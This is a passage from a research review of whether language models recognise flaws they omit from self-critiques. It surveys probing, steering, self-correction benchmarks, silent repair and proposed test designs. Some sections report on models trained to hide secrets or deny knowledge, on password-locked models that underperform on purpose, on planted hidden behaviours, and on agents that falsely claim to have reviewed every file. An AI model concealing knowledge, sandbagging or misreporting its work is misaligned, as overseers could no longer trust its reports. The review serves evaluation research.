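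Finally, they tried patching, which means copying hidden states from a correct solution into the model as it wrote a new one. When they blended the two sets of states equally, Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy fell from 65% to zero because its output became incoherent. Subtracting the error direction in the 7-billion-parameter model raised accuracy from 33% to 47%. Those percentages would fit 5 and 7 correct answers out of 15, so the whole gain could come from two more problems solved.

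Yuan and colleagues conclude that the signal is "diagnostic, not causal". Their experiments show that these interventions were poor ways to improve mathematics answers, but leave open whether the model uses the signal for something else. Blending in states that don't fit the surrounding text can make a model perform worse, whatever information those states contain. An error signal could also affect how confident a model sounds or whether it objects, even if the model can't find a better solution. Testing this would require changing the signal and checking whether the model's judgements or critiques change. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, a different intervention changed how well models detected errors.

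### Detecting a planted error without predicting failure

Planted errors make some of the controls easier because researchers can create two versions of the same problem that differ only in the error. Goel and colleagues did this in *The Knowing-Saying Gap* with arithmetic problems of two to four steps. They replaced one step's result with a wrong value and carried that value through the later steps. The five kinds of error included adding one to the right result, multiplying it by ten, and giving it in the wrong unit.

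Because of this pairing, problem difficulty can't explain how a linear probe detected the errors with an AUROC above 0.98 in all five models. When the researchers tested the probe only on problems it had not seen in any version, its score changed by at most 0.003. They also trained it on four kinds of error and tested it on the fifth. Its AUROC stayed above 0.91 whichever kind they held out, so it can't have relied only on features specific to each kind of error.

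But the probe may still have relied on more general features of the text, such as the longer number produced by multiplying a result by ten. Goel and colleagues also trained a probe on the average of the model's token vectors before any layer had processed them. These vectors contain information about individual tokens but not about whether a calculation is right, yet this probe already reached about 0.91. They argue that the signal comes from the model's computation, because a probe that read only the last token at that stage scored exactly 0.5. However, if every prompt ended in the same token, that score would be 0.5 whatever the earlier text contained. They compared the probe with measures of the model's uncertainty, but a simple classifier trained on the text would have been a better control.

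Goel and colleagues then asked whether the probe could predict which planted errors would make the model's final answer wrong. They counted a failure only if the model solved the clean version but got the version with the error wrong. The probe's AUROC was between 0.47 and 0.53, no better than guessing.

This result is compatible with the near-perfect detection. Every item in the failure test contained an error, so a probe could correctly give them all high scores and still be unable to rank them by their consequences. The failure test may also have been weak, because the models solved only 23–31% of the clean problems, so in most cases the planted error had no correct answer to change. The very low accuracy of the model that reasoned step by step, mentioned earlier, is also partly a problem with the task, since its accuracy on clean problems also fell, from 29.1% to 12.8%.

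A further experiment gives some evidence about whether the models used the signal. When the probe detected an error, the researchers had the model redo the previous step and continue from the new result. The probe then flagged an error in 32–39% of cases instead of 96–100%, but accuracy did not rise to match. This suggests that whatever the probe detected did not directly cause most wrong answers, though small models may also have made new mistakes when they redid the step.

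The models almost never expressed doubt unless prompted, and asking them for a confidence score did not make them more accurate. But nobody asked them whether an earlier step was wrong, so Goel and colleagues leave open whether the models could have reported the planted errors. They do show that the models contained information correlated with those errors.

### When it is fair to say that the model knew

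To show that the model's hidden states contain information about the wrong divisor in the exam-score program, researchers could have the model write many versions of the program from the same prompt, some with the right divisor and some without. A probe should separate the two groups in programs it has not seen, and do better than both a simple text classifier and probes trained on random labels. It should also work on similar mistakes absent from its training data, such as a wrong count in a program that averages temperatures. The mistakes should be the model's own, because planted ones may differ from natural ones in ways the probe could detect.

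Passing these tests would justify saying that the hidden states contain information about the error, but not that the model knew about it. To support that claim, researchers would need to change the signal and see a specific effect on the model's behaviour. Weakening the signal should make the model more likely to accept the wrong divisor when asked about it, and strengthening it should make the model more likely to object. Random changes of the same size should have little effect, as should making the same change on unrelated questions. Otherwise, the intervention may only have damaged the model or made it more critical in general.

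If the model passed both sets of tests, it would be reasonable to say that it knew about the error in the limited sense that it had the information and used it. The tests would not show whether it could have reported the error in a critique. If it correctly identifies the divisor bug in a fresh session, and does not report the same bug in sound programs, then its original critique left out something it could have reported. If it can't name the bug however the researchers ask, better prompting is unlikely to help, even though the hidden states contain a usable signal.

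## Behaviour that reveals an unmentioned error

Researchers can use a model's behaviour, without training a probe, to show that it is able to correct an error it has left alone. They can present the same error once as the model's own text and once as the user's, and see whether the model corrects only the user's. They can also look for right answers that follow wrong reasoning, which may mean the model corrected a mistake without mentioning it.

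### The same error in the model's text and the user's

Ken Tsui's *Self-Correction Bench* (July 2025) tests whether a model corrects the same error in its own reply and in a user's message. In one example, the question asks for the sum of 1 and 1, and the wrong answer is 3. When Tsui places this answer at the start of the model's reply and lets the model continue, the model stops without correcting it. When the user's message contains both the question and the wrong answer, the model corrects the answer and explains that the sum is 2.

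Tsui measures the difference as follows:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's text / accuracy with the error in the user's text)

Accuracy is the fraction of items on which the model reaches the right final answer despite the error. If a model's accuracy is 28% for errors in its own text and 80% for errors in the user's text, its blind spot is 1 − 0.28 / 0.80 = 0.65. A blind spot of 0 means the source of the error makes no difference to accuracy, and a negative one means the model does better with its own text. Because the measure depends only on the ratio of the two accuracies, 2.8% and 8% would also give 0.65, even though such a model would rarely correct errors from either source.

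The benchmark has 286 very simple questions, 1,313 school mathematics problems and 448 harder mathematics problems. Tsui had GPT-4.1 write the errors for the school problems. The errors in the harder problems are real mistakes that another language model made. The table gives average accuracy for 14 open models that don't reason at length before answering. The last column gives their accuracy when Tsui added the word "Wait" after the error in the model's text.

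| Items | Error in user's text | Error in model's text | Model's text plus "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple questions | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| School mathematics | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| Harder mathematics | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

The average blind spot was 64.5%, but the models differed widely. On the simple questions, Llama 4 Scout corrected 97.6% of the errors in its own text, while Qwen3-14B, with its reasoning mode switched off, corrected 0.4%. Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, had an average blind spot of 41.4%. Its blind spot was largest on the simplest questions, where it corrected 99.7% of the user's errors and 42.7% of its own, a difference that a lack of knowledge can't explain.

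However, the swap changes both who appears to have made the error and where the model starts writing. When the error is in the user's message, the model begins a new reply. When the error is in the model's own text, the model continues a reply that may already look complete, so it is natural to stop there. Tsui acknowledges that his design can't separate these two effects. The blind spot may therefore arise more because the answer looks finished than because the model appears to have written it.

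The benchmark also doesn't prompt the model for a critique. In both versions, the model responds to the text it is given, and a silent correction counts as much as an announced one. A model with a large blind spot might still report the error if a user asked what was wrong with the answer.

### What made the models correct themselves

Adding "Wait" reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%, from 64.5% to about 7%. The word doesn't indicate where the error is, so the models must already have been able to find and fix many of the errors they had left uncorrected. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. All three words hint that something is wrong, and since every item in the benchmark contains an error, the results can't show how often "Wait" would lead a model to abandon a right answer.

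Tsui also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 pieces of reasoning, many of them containing corrections, written by other models. This cut its average blind spot by 76.0%. Over 98% of the training examples came from non-mathematical sources, yet the rate at which the model corrected its own text on school mathematics rose from 1.9% to 36.3%. The model therefore seems to have learned a general habit of correcting itself rather than the mathematics needed for these problems.

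On the simple questions, the fall in the blind spot slightly overstates this improvement. The fine-tuned model corrected far more of the errors in its own text (61.9%, up from 13.6%) but fewer of the user's (67.8%, down from 79.7%), and its blind spot fell from 0.83 to 0.09. If it had still corrected 79.7% of the user's errors, the blind spot would have been about 0.22.

Models already trained to reason had small blind spots, and some had negative ones. For example, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 solved 91.6% of school problems when the error was in its own text and 88.9% when it was in the user's. The 64.5% figure therefore applies only to models that answer without long reasoning.

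In a further experiment, Tsui recorded the hidden state at the last token of each error and averaged the difference between the model-text and user-text versions. He then subtracted this average from the hidden state while Llama 3.1 8B was processing an error in its own text. Subtracting it at a moderate strength raised the model's accuracy on school mathematics from 1.9% to 25.8%. Subtracting a random vector of the same length left accuracy at 1.9%.

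This is good evidence that Llama's representation of the conversation affects whether it corrects an error. The representation is only part of the explanation, because accuracy was still far below the 65.2% that the model reached when the error was in the user's text. Adding "Wait" barely moved the hidden state in this direction, so the word must work mainly in some other way.

### When the model made the mistake itself

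Tsui found a much smaller effect for natural errors. He took mistakes that three small models had made and left uncorrected in their own answers, then showed each model its mistakes as if the user had written them. The models reached the right answer in only 4.3–10.8% of cases, depending on the model and the type of question.

He could not calculate a blind spot for these errors, because he selected only mistakes that the models had failed to correct in their own text, so their accuracy there was necessarily zero. The formula would give a blind spot of 1 even for a model that corrected just one of the mistakes when they were presented as the user's.

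Tsui treats the 4.3–10.8% as a lower bound on the share of their own mistakes that the models had the knowledge to catch. The figure could be too low as a measure of recognition, because a model that points out the mistake but can't find the right answer gets no credit. It could also be too high, because a model might get the right answer by redoing the problem without noticing its original mistake. The samples are also small, with 76 to 274 mistakes in each test.

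The low figures don't seem to be due only to real mistakes being harder to spot than artificial ones. The errors in the harder mathematics set are also real, but a different model made them. When those errors appeared in the user's text, Qwen2.5-7B reached the right answer 57.6% of the time. With its own mistakes, it did so 6.4% of the time, or 12.5% once Tsui removed the two most difficult sources of problems. This suggests that who made the mistake matters a good deal. However, the two tests use different problems, and Qwen2.5-7B had already failed to solve the ones behind its own mistakes, while it may find the others easy.

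### Right answers after wrong reasoning

Reasoning models can correct an error either in the reasoning they write first or in the final answer that follows. Phan and colleagues (March 2026) compared the two in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*. They tested Qwen3-4B and three "R1 models", which are smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters.

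For each problem, the researchers had GPT-5 write the opening of a line of reasoning and stop just after an arithmetic error. They placed this text at the start of the tested model's reasoning and let the model continue. One problem is about Janet, whose ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four, and sells the rest for $2 each. The planted reasoning contained the error 3 + 4 = 6. The 32-billion-parameter R1 model continued from there, calculated that Janet had ten eggs left, and concluded that she made $20. In its final answer, however, it correctly wrote that 3 + 4 = 7, that nine eggs were left, and that Janet made $18, without mentioning that it had changed anything.

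On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the R1 models made silent repairs like this in 55–78% of cases and corrected the error within their reasoning in fewer than 6%. On MATH500, a harder set, they made silent repairs in 41–59% of cases. Qwen3-4B corrected 42.7% of the GSM8K errors in its reasoning and silently repaired another 20.1%.

Silent repair did not fully restore accuracy. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) measures recovery by comparing a model's performance with and without a planted thought. The 32-billion-parameter R1 model answered 94.5% of GSM8K problems correctly without a planted error and at most about 80% with one.

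Phan and colleagues also examined reasoning that they had not altered. At most 1.9% of these samples had wrong reasoning followed by a right answer. This percentage exaggerates the contrast with planted errors, because it is a share of all samples, including those whose reasoning was right and needed no repair. The share of wrong reasoning that the models repaired is a fairer measure. For the 8-billion-parameter R1 model, 15.6% of samples had wrong reasoning and a wrong answer, and 1.9% had wrong reasoning and a right answer, so the model repaired 1.9 / (15.6 + 1.9), or about 11%, of its wrong reasoning.

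| R1 model, on GSM8K | Silent repairs of planted errors | Silent repairs in unaltered reasoning, as a share of all samples | The same repairs, as a share of wrong reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 55.1% | 1.9% | About 11% |
| 14 billion parameters | 77.4% | 0.5% | About 7% |
| 32 billion parameters | 74.0% | 0.5% | About 9% |

The difference is still large, though the last column rests on small numbers of repairs.

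Silent repairs also appear to be rare in models without a separate reasoning stage. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, searched the unaltered work of five such models for mistakes that a later step corrected without comment. In one example, GPT-4o wrote the impossible equation y = 2 × y for a number of bananas, then used y = 2 × 70 without mentioning the change. Such cases made up at most 0.12% of correct responses on GSM8K and about 2% on two harder sets. The researchers thought the models had probably memorised the answers to these problems, and found no convincing evidence of silent repair apart from that.

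### Remembered answers and fresh calculations

Memorisation could also explain the repairs of planted errors, because the models may have seen GSM8K during training. To test this, Phan and colleagues had GPT-5 rewrite the problems with new stories and numbers. In one problem, Janet's 16 eggs became Carlos's 30 oranges, and the answer changed from 18 to 16. The R1 models still made silent repairs in 69–72% of cases, and Qwen3-4B's rate rose to 48.7%. This check is convincing because the models can't have memorised the answers to new problems.

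The model might also have ignored its reasoning and solved the problem again in the final answer. The researchers tested this in two ways. They hid the question, leaving the model only the faulty reasoning to work from, and they made the final answer begin with "Based on my thinking above". The percentages below are for silent repairs on GSM8K.

| Model | Original test | Question hidden | Answer refers to reasoning |
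|---|---|---|---|
| R1, 8 billion | 55.1% | 41.4% | 31.6% |
| R1, 14 billion | 77.4% | 62.0% | 55.3% |
| R1, 32 billion | 74.0% | 66.8% | 62.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 20.1% | 12.1% | 12.2% |

The results do not fully support Phan and colleagues' conclusion that the models were not simply bypassing the faulty reasoning. In the printed example with the question hidden, the reasoning still says that Janet eats three eggs and bakes with four, so the model could add those numbers again without noticing that the earlier sum was wrong. In the original example, too, the final answer works through the whole problem from the number of eggs to the price. In both cases, the model may have redone the calculation correctly without finding the mistake.

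In another variation, the researchers ended the reasoning immediately after the planted error, and the R1 models silently repaired it in 67–80% of GSM8K cases. The models could not check the error in their reasoning, but they could redo the calculation in the final answer. Silent repair therefore shows that a model can avoid relying on an error, but not that it recognised the error and chose not to mention it.

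### Computing and testing the critique vector

Phan and colleagues looked for a sign of recognition in the hidden states. For each of 1,000 GSM8K training problems, they compared a clean run, in which both the reasoning and the final answer were right, with a run in which the model had silently repaired a planted error. They averaged the hidden states over the words of each final answer. The critique vector v at a given layer is the average difference between the two runs:

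v = average over problems of (h with repair − h in the clean run)

In an invented example with two problems and hidden states of two numbers, the repair runs have the states (3, 1) and (5, 2), and the clean runs have (1, 1) and (2, 0). The differences are (2, 0) and (3, 2), so v is (2.5, 1). To steer the model, the researchers add a multiple of this vector to its hidden state as it writes:

h′ = h + αv

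A positive α pushes the model towards the repair runs, and a negative α pushes it away. When the researchers translated the vector into words with the logit lens, the top results included "Wait" and "however" for the largest R1 model, and "wrongly" and "Nope" for Qwen3-4B.

The vector may partly represent the presence of faulty reasoning, because only the repair runs contained any. To check, the researchers trained a probe to tell repair runs from clean runs, then tested it on runs in which the model had failed to repair the planted error. The probe classed 34–70% of these failed runs as repairs, depending on the model and the test, compared with at least 98.6% of real repairs. A probe that detected only repair should have classed few of the failed runs as repairs. This one responds to something that goes with repair, but it also seems to respond to the faulty reasoning itself.

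A new probe, trained only on runs with planted errors, separated repaired runs from unrepaired ones with AUROCs of 0.89 to 0.99 on GSM8K. Since both groups had planted errors, the presence of an error can't explain the result. But the hidden states came from the final answers, which contained the right calculation in repaired runs and a wrong one in unrepaired runs. The probe could have detected that difference rather than whether the model had recognised the original mistake.

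Steering gives better evidence that the vector affects how models deal with errors. Qwen3-4B answered 77% of GSM8K problems correctly when the researchers planted an error. Adding the vector raised this to nearly 90%, and subtracting it lowered it to just above 50%.

The vector also affected a task closer to critique, in which the model reads someone else's solution and gives the number of the first wrong step, or reports that there is none. On BIG-Bench Mistake, a set of reasoning tasks, adding the vector raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on flawed solutions from 52% to 56%. On ProcessBench, a set of mathematics solutions, adding it raised the four models' overall accuracy by about two percentage points, and subtracting it lowered their accuracy. A vector made from the word "wrong" had small and inconsistent effects. Adding the critique vector sometimes made models reject sound solutions, so part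 of its effect may be to make models object more readily.

The gains were modest on standard tests without planted errors. The largest R1 model, for instance, improved from 94.3% to 95.0% on MATH500. The 14-billion-parameter model fell from 71.3% to 70.3% on GSM8K, although Phan and colleagues describe the gains as consistent. These results are easier to reconcile with Yuan and colleagues' largely unsuccessful attempts to improve answers by steering, because those attempts also involved natural errors.

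### Why planted errors are easier to catch

Planted errors probably have larger effects than natural ones mainly because an experimenter can plant them in problems that the model can solve. The largest R1 model solves about 19 in 20 GSM8K problems by itself, so it would usually be able to repair an error planted in a randomly chosen problem. Its natural errors are concentrated in the remaining problems, where it may be unable to find the right calculation.

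Natural errors have also survived the model's own checks. A reasoning model may write a wrong sum, notice it, and fix it before reaching a conclusion. Researchers who collect only wrong conclusions will miss these corrections and be left with mistakes that the model is unusually bad at catching. A planted error hasn't been through this selection, and it may be one the model would be unlikely to write, such as 3 + 4 = 6.

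Older experiments show that the type of planted error also matters. In *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, Yee, Li and colleagues (2024) changed numbers in correct solutions by GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B. They then had each model continue its own altered solution, and separated announced corrections from silent ones by hand. Their study described a form of silent repair in earlier models before Phan and colleagues presented it as a new discovery.

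All three models recovered more often when a number was 101 too high than when it was 1 too high. A further experiment tested only GPT-4, which recovered most often from copying errors, since the right value appeared earlier in the text, and least often from errors repeated in a later step. Natural errors may be harder to catch than conspicuous planted ones, because they can be small and later steps may already depend on them by the time a model critiques its finished work.

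Yee and colleagues also found that making an error more obvious didn't always make a model more likely to mention it. With larger errors, GPT-4 announced more of its corrections and made fewer silent ones, but Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 mainly made more silent corrections. When the researchers told the models to be careful to notice and fix mistakes, all three announced more of their corrections.

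### Which errors matter for self-critique

Natural errors matter most, because they are the ones a self-critique is meant to report. Planted errors can show that a model can have an ability without using it, and can help identify what activates that ability, but they are a poor guide to how many more flaws a better critique would reveal. If the teacher's model corrected a wrong divisor that someone had planted in the exam-score program, it might still be unable to see the mistake in a divisor it had chosen itself.

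Critiques could also reveal more natural errors than the low figures suggest. Tsui's came from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Tsui and Phan et al. both counted correct final answers, which leaves out flaws that a model could identify in a critique but not repair.

A request for a critique also gives the model a new turn and a reason to look for mistakes, which many of these tests do not. The model may therefore report some errors that it would have passed over while continuing its own text.

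## A step-by-step test for unreported flaws

Researchers testing an ordinary model can only infer what it recognises. If they train a piece of knowledge into a model, they know what a complete account would contain, which removes much of this uncertainty. These experiments show which methods recover hidden knowledge and which mistakes a test for the critique gap has to avoid, but they don't measure the gap in ordinary models.

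### Models trained to keep a secret

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of model to use a piece of information while denying that they had it. One kind gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", without saying it. Another follows an instruction written in its prompt in Base64, a code that turns text into letters, digits and symbols, but won't reveal the instruction. The third gives advice suited to a user of one gender but claims not to know the user's gender.

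The researchers first checked that the models had learned their secrets. For example, they gave the gender models two-choice questions whose right answer depended on the user's gender. All three kinds of model did far better on such tasks than the original models, and about as well as the original models did when the prompt included the secret.

A smaller language model, the auditor, then had to guess each secret. The most successful method was prefilling, in which the researchers write the start of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and let the model continue. In a variant, the model writes the user's next message. With either method, the auditor guessed the gender and the coded instruction correctly more than 90% of the time. Neither method worked well on the secret word, apparently because training had suppressed that English word. Prefilling worked noticeably better when the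 researchers also asked for the word in another language.

Reading the hidden states, for example with the logit lens, also helped the auditor, but less. One reason is that a model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, so its hidden states at that moment may contain no trace of the secret. A probe may likewise find nothing during a self-critique if the model never considers the flaw.

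As a control, Cywiński and colleagues took the same readings from the original models. These didn't help the auditor, except with the coded instruction, which the original model could already partly decode. In an earlier version of their study, the researchers had trained two of the three kinds of model on little except the secret, which left such strong traces in the hidden states that reading them seemed unrealistically effective. They fixed this by adding ten times as much unrelated conversation to the training set.

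### Checking that the knowledge is there

A model that denies knowing something may not know it. In *Did you lie?*, a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) point out that training may have taught the model to deny it by reflex, or changed what the model believes. They reviewed seven families of models that were supposed to be hiding beliefs and found limited evidence that the models held those beliefs. One of Cywiński's models, trained to treat the user as female, assumed that the user was male 23% of the time on new tasks.

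Cooney and colleagues therefore trained 13 models that reason in writing before they answer. One reasons that the user is female and uses feminine forms when translating the user's sentence into French, but denies knowing the user's gender when asked. To verify the hidden beliefs, the researchers discarded any response whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the belief. On tasks unlike those in training, the better of two sets of gender models acted on the belief 78% of the time.

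The researchers used these models to test lie detectors. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies and the share of honest answers that a detector identifies correctly. Guessing scores 0.5. Three detectors based on hidden states or token probabilities had median scores of 0.81 to 0.85 when prompts told ordinary models to lie. On the 13 trained models, their scores fell to between 0.50 and 0.65. A language model that read the trained models' written reasoning scored 0.82, but it had an advantage because the researchers had selected for beliefs that showed in that reasoning.

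Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is somewhat circular. To verify that a model holds a belief it denies, researchers need a way to detect that belief, so they can build tests only around beliefs they can already detect. Any measurement of the critique gap has the same limit, since it can include only flaws that some method reveals.

### Password-locked critiques

In an older experiment, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, 2024) hid a skill instead of a fact. They trained models to perform well only if the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. One of the tasks was critiquing code. GPT-4 made its own solutions to programming problems incorrect and explained what was wrong, which gave 3,726 usable examples. The locked model had to explain each error, and its critique counted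 as valid if an automatic comparison found it close enough in meaning to GPT-4's.

The researchers then tried to restore the hidden skill without the password. Fine-tuning on a few good examples restored nearly all of the model's ability to write programs and solve mathematics problems. A few examples also improved its critiques, but they stayed well below the level the model reached with the password. Performance came very close to that level when the examples came from the strong model that the locked model had been trained to imitate, so the shortfall was probably due to examples that the locked model couldn't easily copy. Reinforcement learning also recovered most of the critiquing skill, as long as the weak model's critiques were good enough to receive some reward.

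The password hid the model's whole ability to write good critiques, whereas an ordinary model that overlooks the divisor may still describe the crash well. The results are therefore only loosely relevant to the critique gap, but the definition behind them is useful. Greenblatt and colleagues say that a model has a capability if some reasonable prompt elicits it, meaning a prompt that doesn't itself supply the capability. A prompt containing a French–English dictionary would not be a reasonable way to test whether a model can translate French words. A direct question about a flaw may also supply the ability it is meant to test.

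### Planting knowledge of a particular flaw

The ideal experiment would teach a model a fact that makes some of its own work wrong, then ask it to criticise that work. No 2026 study seems to have done exactly this, although a few come close.

*Split Personality Training* (2026) used a model that had learned about fictional "reward hacks", which are ways of raising a model's score without doing the task better. The researchers trained a second "honest persona" into the model to review each answer after it was written, and this persona detected the planted behaviour with 96% accuracy. Outsiders can't tell that these are hacks, so the persona was probably using the model's own knowledge, though the researchers concede that it may have relied partly on shortcuts. Each review also ends in a pass-or-fail verdict, which can be correct even if the review doesn't name the right hack.

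False reports are a serious problem in such experiments. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, tested seven models with planted behaviours, such as slipping a poisonous ingredient into fish recipes, and an eighth with none. They used an existing method, Introspection Adapters, which adds a small set of weights that makes a model describe what it learned in fine-tuning. The share of correct descriptions ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the behaviour and the training. Where almost none were correct, the model described a wrong behaviour more than 95% of the time. Kutsyk and Zieliński's own method worked to some degree on all seven behaviours and roughly halved the rate of false reports, but it needs the data used to fine-tune the model.

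The closest match for reviewing is *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI agents that inspect collections of files. The researchers planted defects in the files and recorded separately whether the agent had read every line needed to spot a defect and whether its final review reported it. They first checked each defect by giving a model only the relevant files. The model had to report the defect, stop reporting it once they had removed it, and need all of those files to find it.

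Agents that falsely claimed to have reviewed everything missed defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had opened every file. But an agent can read a defect without recognising it, and the agents had not written the files themselves, so the study's checks are more useful here than its results.

### Seven steps for an ordinary model

With an ordinary model, researchers have to establish both that a flaw exists and that the model recognises it. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) sets a partial precedent, because it asks for a model's belief separately from the statement the model makes under pressure to lie. A test for unreported flaws could run as follows:

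1. The researchers collect the model's own faulty answers on tasks where they can check each flaw, and list the flaws without consulting the model's critiques.
2. In fresh sessions, they ask the model several times to name everything wrong with each answer.
3. They score the critiques flaw by flaw, and count the false complaints.
4. In further fresh sessions, they ask about each listed flaw directly, mixing these questions with decoys that describe flaws the answer doesn't have.
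5. They calculate an internal score from hidden states recorded before any direct question.
6. They repeat the comparison with equal computing effort for the critiques and the direct questions.
7. They report the number of recognised but unmentioned flaws, with its uncertainty.

This test counts particular flaws, unlike the best-of-N comparison that Saunders and colleagues used. Its scoring resembles a method that Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) used in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*. They studied Chinese models trained to avoid politically sensitive subjects, such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. They compiled more than 1,500 facts for 90 questions and recorded whether each response mentioned, omitted or contradicted each fact.

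Ten ordinary responses per question from Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, one of the models, included 26% of the facts. After fine-tuning on general examples of honesty, its responses included 73%. The examples were unrelated to the censored subjects, so the extra facts must have come from what the model had already learned. These percentages aren't typical of models' answers in general, because the researchers chose questions that often drew false answers, and political censorship is an unusual reason for leaving something out.

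### Deciding whether a critique mentions a flaw

Loose scoring could hide the gap between the flaws a model recognises and those it reports. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) credits a reviewer with finding a security flaw only if the finding explains what triggers the failure, which operation becomes unsafe and which security condition it violates. By a similar standard, a critique of the exam-score program would have to explain that the average is wrong because the count still includes the dropped score, not just say that "the calculation may be inaccurate".

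*Tampered ML* (2026) gives an AI judge equally strict instructions for planted flaws in machine-learning research. The judge may not count a match just because the critique and the flaw description mention the same procedure, or piece one together from unrelated remarks. It must also consider whether the critique claims that the flaw is present or only raises the possibility. These rules matter for pooled critiques, where a vague remark in one and a relevant detail in another could together look like a complete finding.

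People should check a sample of the AI judge's decisions. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), three AI judges agreed only moderately with experts and disagreed with one another. The benchmark compares cases in which an agent should halt an analysis with cases in which it should go ahead. In an audited sample, the gap in agents' accuracy between the two kinds of case was 73 percentage points when scored from records of what the agents ran, but 25 points when experts judged the meaning of the agents' reports.

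The tester should also break the count down by severity. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a research report in which the model GLM-5.2 listed five limitations of its work. It left out the two that invalidated the result: its main ranking followed directly from weights it had chosen by hand, and it had answered a different question from the one set. Nobody tested whether GLM-5.2 recognised these two problems, so they may not be part of the critique gap, but a score of five out of seven would make the self-critique look much better than it was.

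### Choosing the decoys

Decoys measure how often the model affirms a flaw that isn't there, and they have to be as plausible as the real flaws. If the teacher's decoy were a claim that the exam-score program deletes files, a model could easily reject it and still agree with any plausible complaint.

A corrected version of the same answer makes a good decoy. The researchers fix the divisor, leave everything else alone, and ask again whether the program divides by the wrong number. The question is worded identically both times, so the model can't tell from it which version is faulty. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* reports that review agents often wrote nearly identical findings about a flawed change and its fixed version, which is why this control is demanding. Researchers can also use false complaints about the original answer as decoys. Cooney and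 colleagues did something similar when they asked a model with a secret about the user's gender whether it also knew the user's age or hair colour.

In one case studied by Casademunt and colleagues, counting only correct admissions would have been badly misleading. After each response, they asked Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking whether it had made any inaccurate or biased statements. It reported such statements more often after truthful responses than after untruthful ones. Yet when the researchers presented the responses as another model's work, it judged them nearly as well as an uncensored model did. Since attribution can change the result this much, a test should attribute the real flaws and the decoys to the same author.

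### A worked example

Suppose a model's 100 faulty programs contain 400 real flaws, four in each. The researchers ask for one critique per program, and the critiques mention 220 of the flaws. They then ask about all 400 directly, along with 400 decoys. The model affirms 80% of the real flaws and 15% of the decoys.

Some of that 80% will be guesses. Let r be the share of real flaws that the model recognises. If it always affirms those, and affirms the rest as often as it affirms decoys, then:

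share of real flaws affirmed = r + (1 − r) × share of decoys affirmed

Solving for r gives:

r = (0.80 − 0.15) / (1 − 0.15) = 0.765

The model therefore recognises about 76.5% of the flaws, or 306. It doesn't recognise the other 94, but affirms about 14 of them by guessing, for a total of 320 affirmed. If it recognises every flaw its critiques mention, then the critiques omit 306 − 220 = 86 of the flaws it recognises, or 28%.

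The researchers next pool 16 critiques of each program and count a flaw as mentioned if any of the 16 describes it properly. This raises the number of flaws mentioned to 280 and leaves 26 that the model recognises but doesn't mention.

| | One critique | Sixteen critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Real flaws | 400 | 400 |
| Recognised, after correction for guessing | 306 | 306 |
| Mentioned | 220 | 280 |
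| Recognised but unmentioned | 86 | 26 |
| As a share of recognised flaws | 28% | 8% |
| Approximate 95% interval for the unmentioned flaws | 68 to 104 | 13 to 39 |

The intervals are probably too narrow because they treat each flaw as independent, when a model that misses one flaw in a program may be more likely to miss the others. A better method would repeatedly draw 100 programs at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, and recalculate the gap each time. This would keep the flaws in each program together.

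If the figure of 306 is right, the estimate of 86 is a minimum, because a model can mention a flaw in a critique and then deny it when asked. If the model did this with 20 of the 220 flaws it mentioned, its critiques would have left out 106 of the 306 flaws it recognised on the direct test. The researchers can check this by comparing the two tests for each flaw.

The assumption about guessing could also make the estimate too high, because real flaws that the model doesn't recognise may still look more suspicious than the decoys. If the model affirmed 30% of these flaws by guessing, rather than 15%, r would be (0.80 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30), or about 71%. The model would then recognise 286 flaws, with 66 unmentioned after one critique and only 6 after sixteen. Repeating the estimate with several types of decoy would show how much the result depends on this assumption.

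The correction also gives only a total. The model affirmed about 100 of the 180 flaws that the single critiques left out, and roughly 14 of those affirmations were guesses, but the calculation doesn't identify which ones. To claim that the model recognised a particular flaw, the researchers would need to ask about it repeatedly, in different wordings and with matched decoys.

### Giving both sides the same effort

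A single critique has to cover the whole program, while each direct question is about one flaw. If the model writes about 500 tokens per critique and 2,000 tokens, including reasoning, per answer to a direct question, then four answers use 8,000 tokens, the same as 16 critiques. When token use is matched this way, the gap is 26 flaws instead of 86.

A user who asks for one critique misses 86 flaws that the model would recognise if asked about them. But the model mentions 60 of those in at least one of the further critiques, so it doesn't consistently leave them out. The remaining 26 are more likely to be flaws that it recognises but doesn't mention in response to open requests, although a seventeenth critique might include some of them. Reporting how many flaws remain unmentioned after 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 critiques would show whether the number was levelling off.

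Pooling also collects false complaints. If the single critiques contained 220 real complaints and 55 false ones, 80% would be real. If the pooled critiques contained 280 real complaints and 420 distinct false ones, only 40% would be real. The gap would be smaller, but anyone checking the list would have many more false complaints to rule out. Researchers could also require a flaw to appear in at least two critiques, but they should choose the rule before they see the results.

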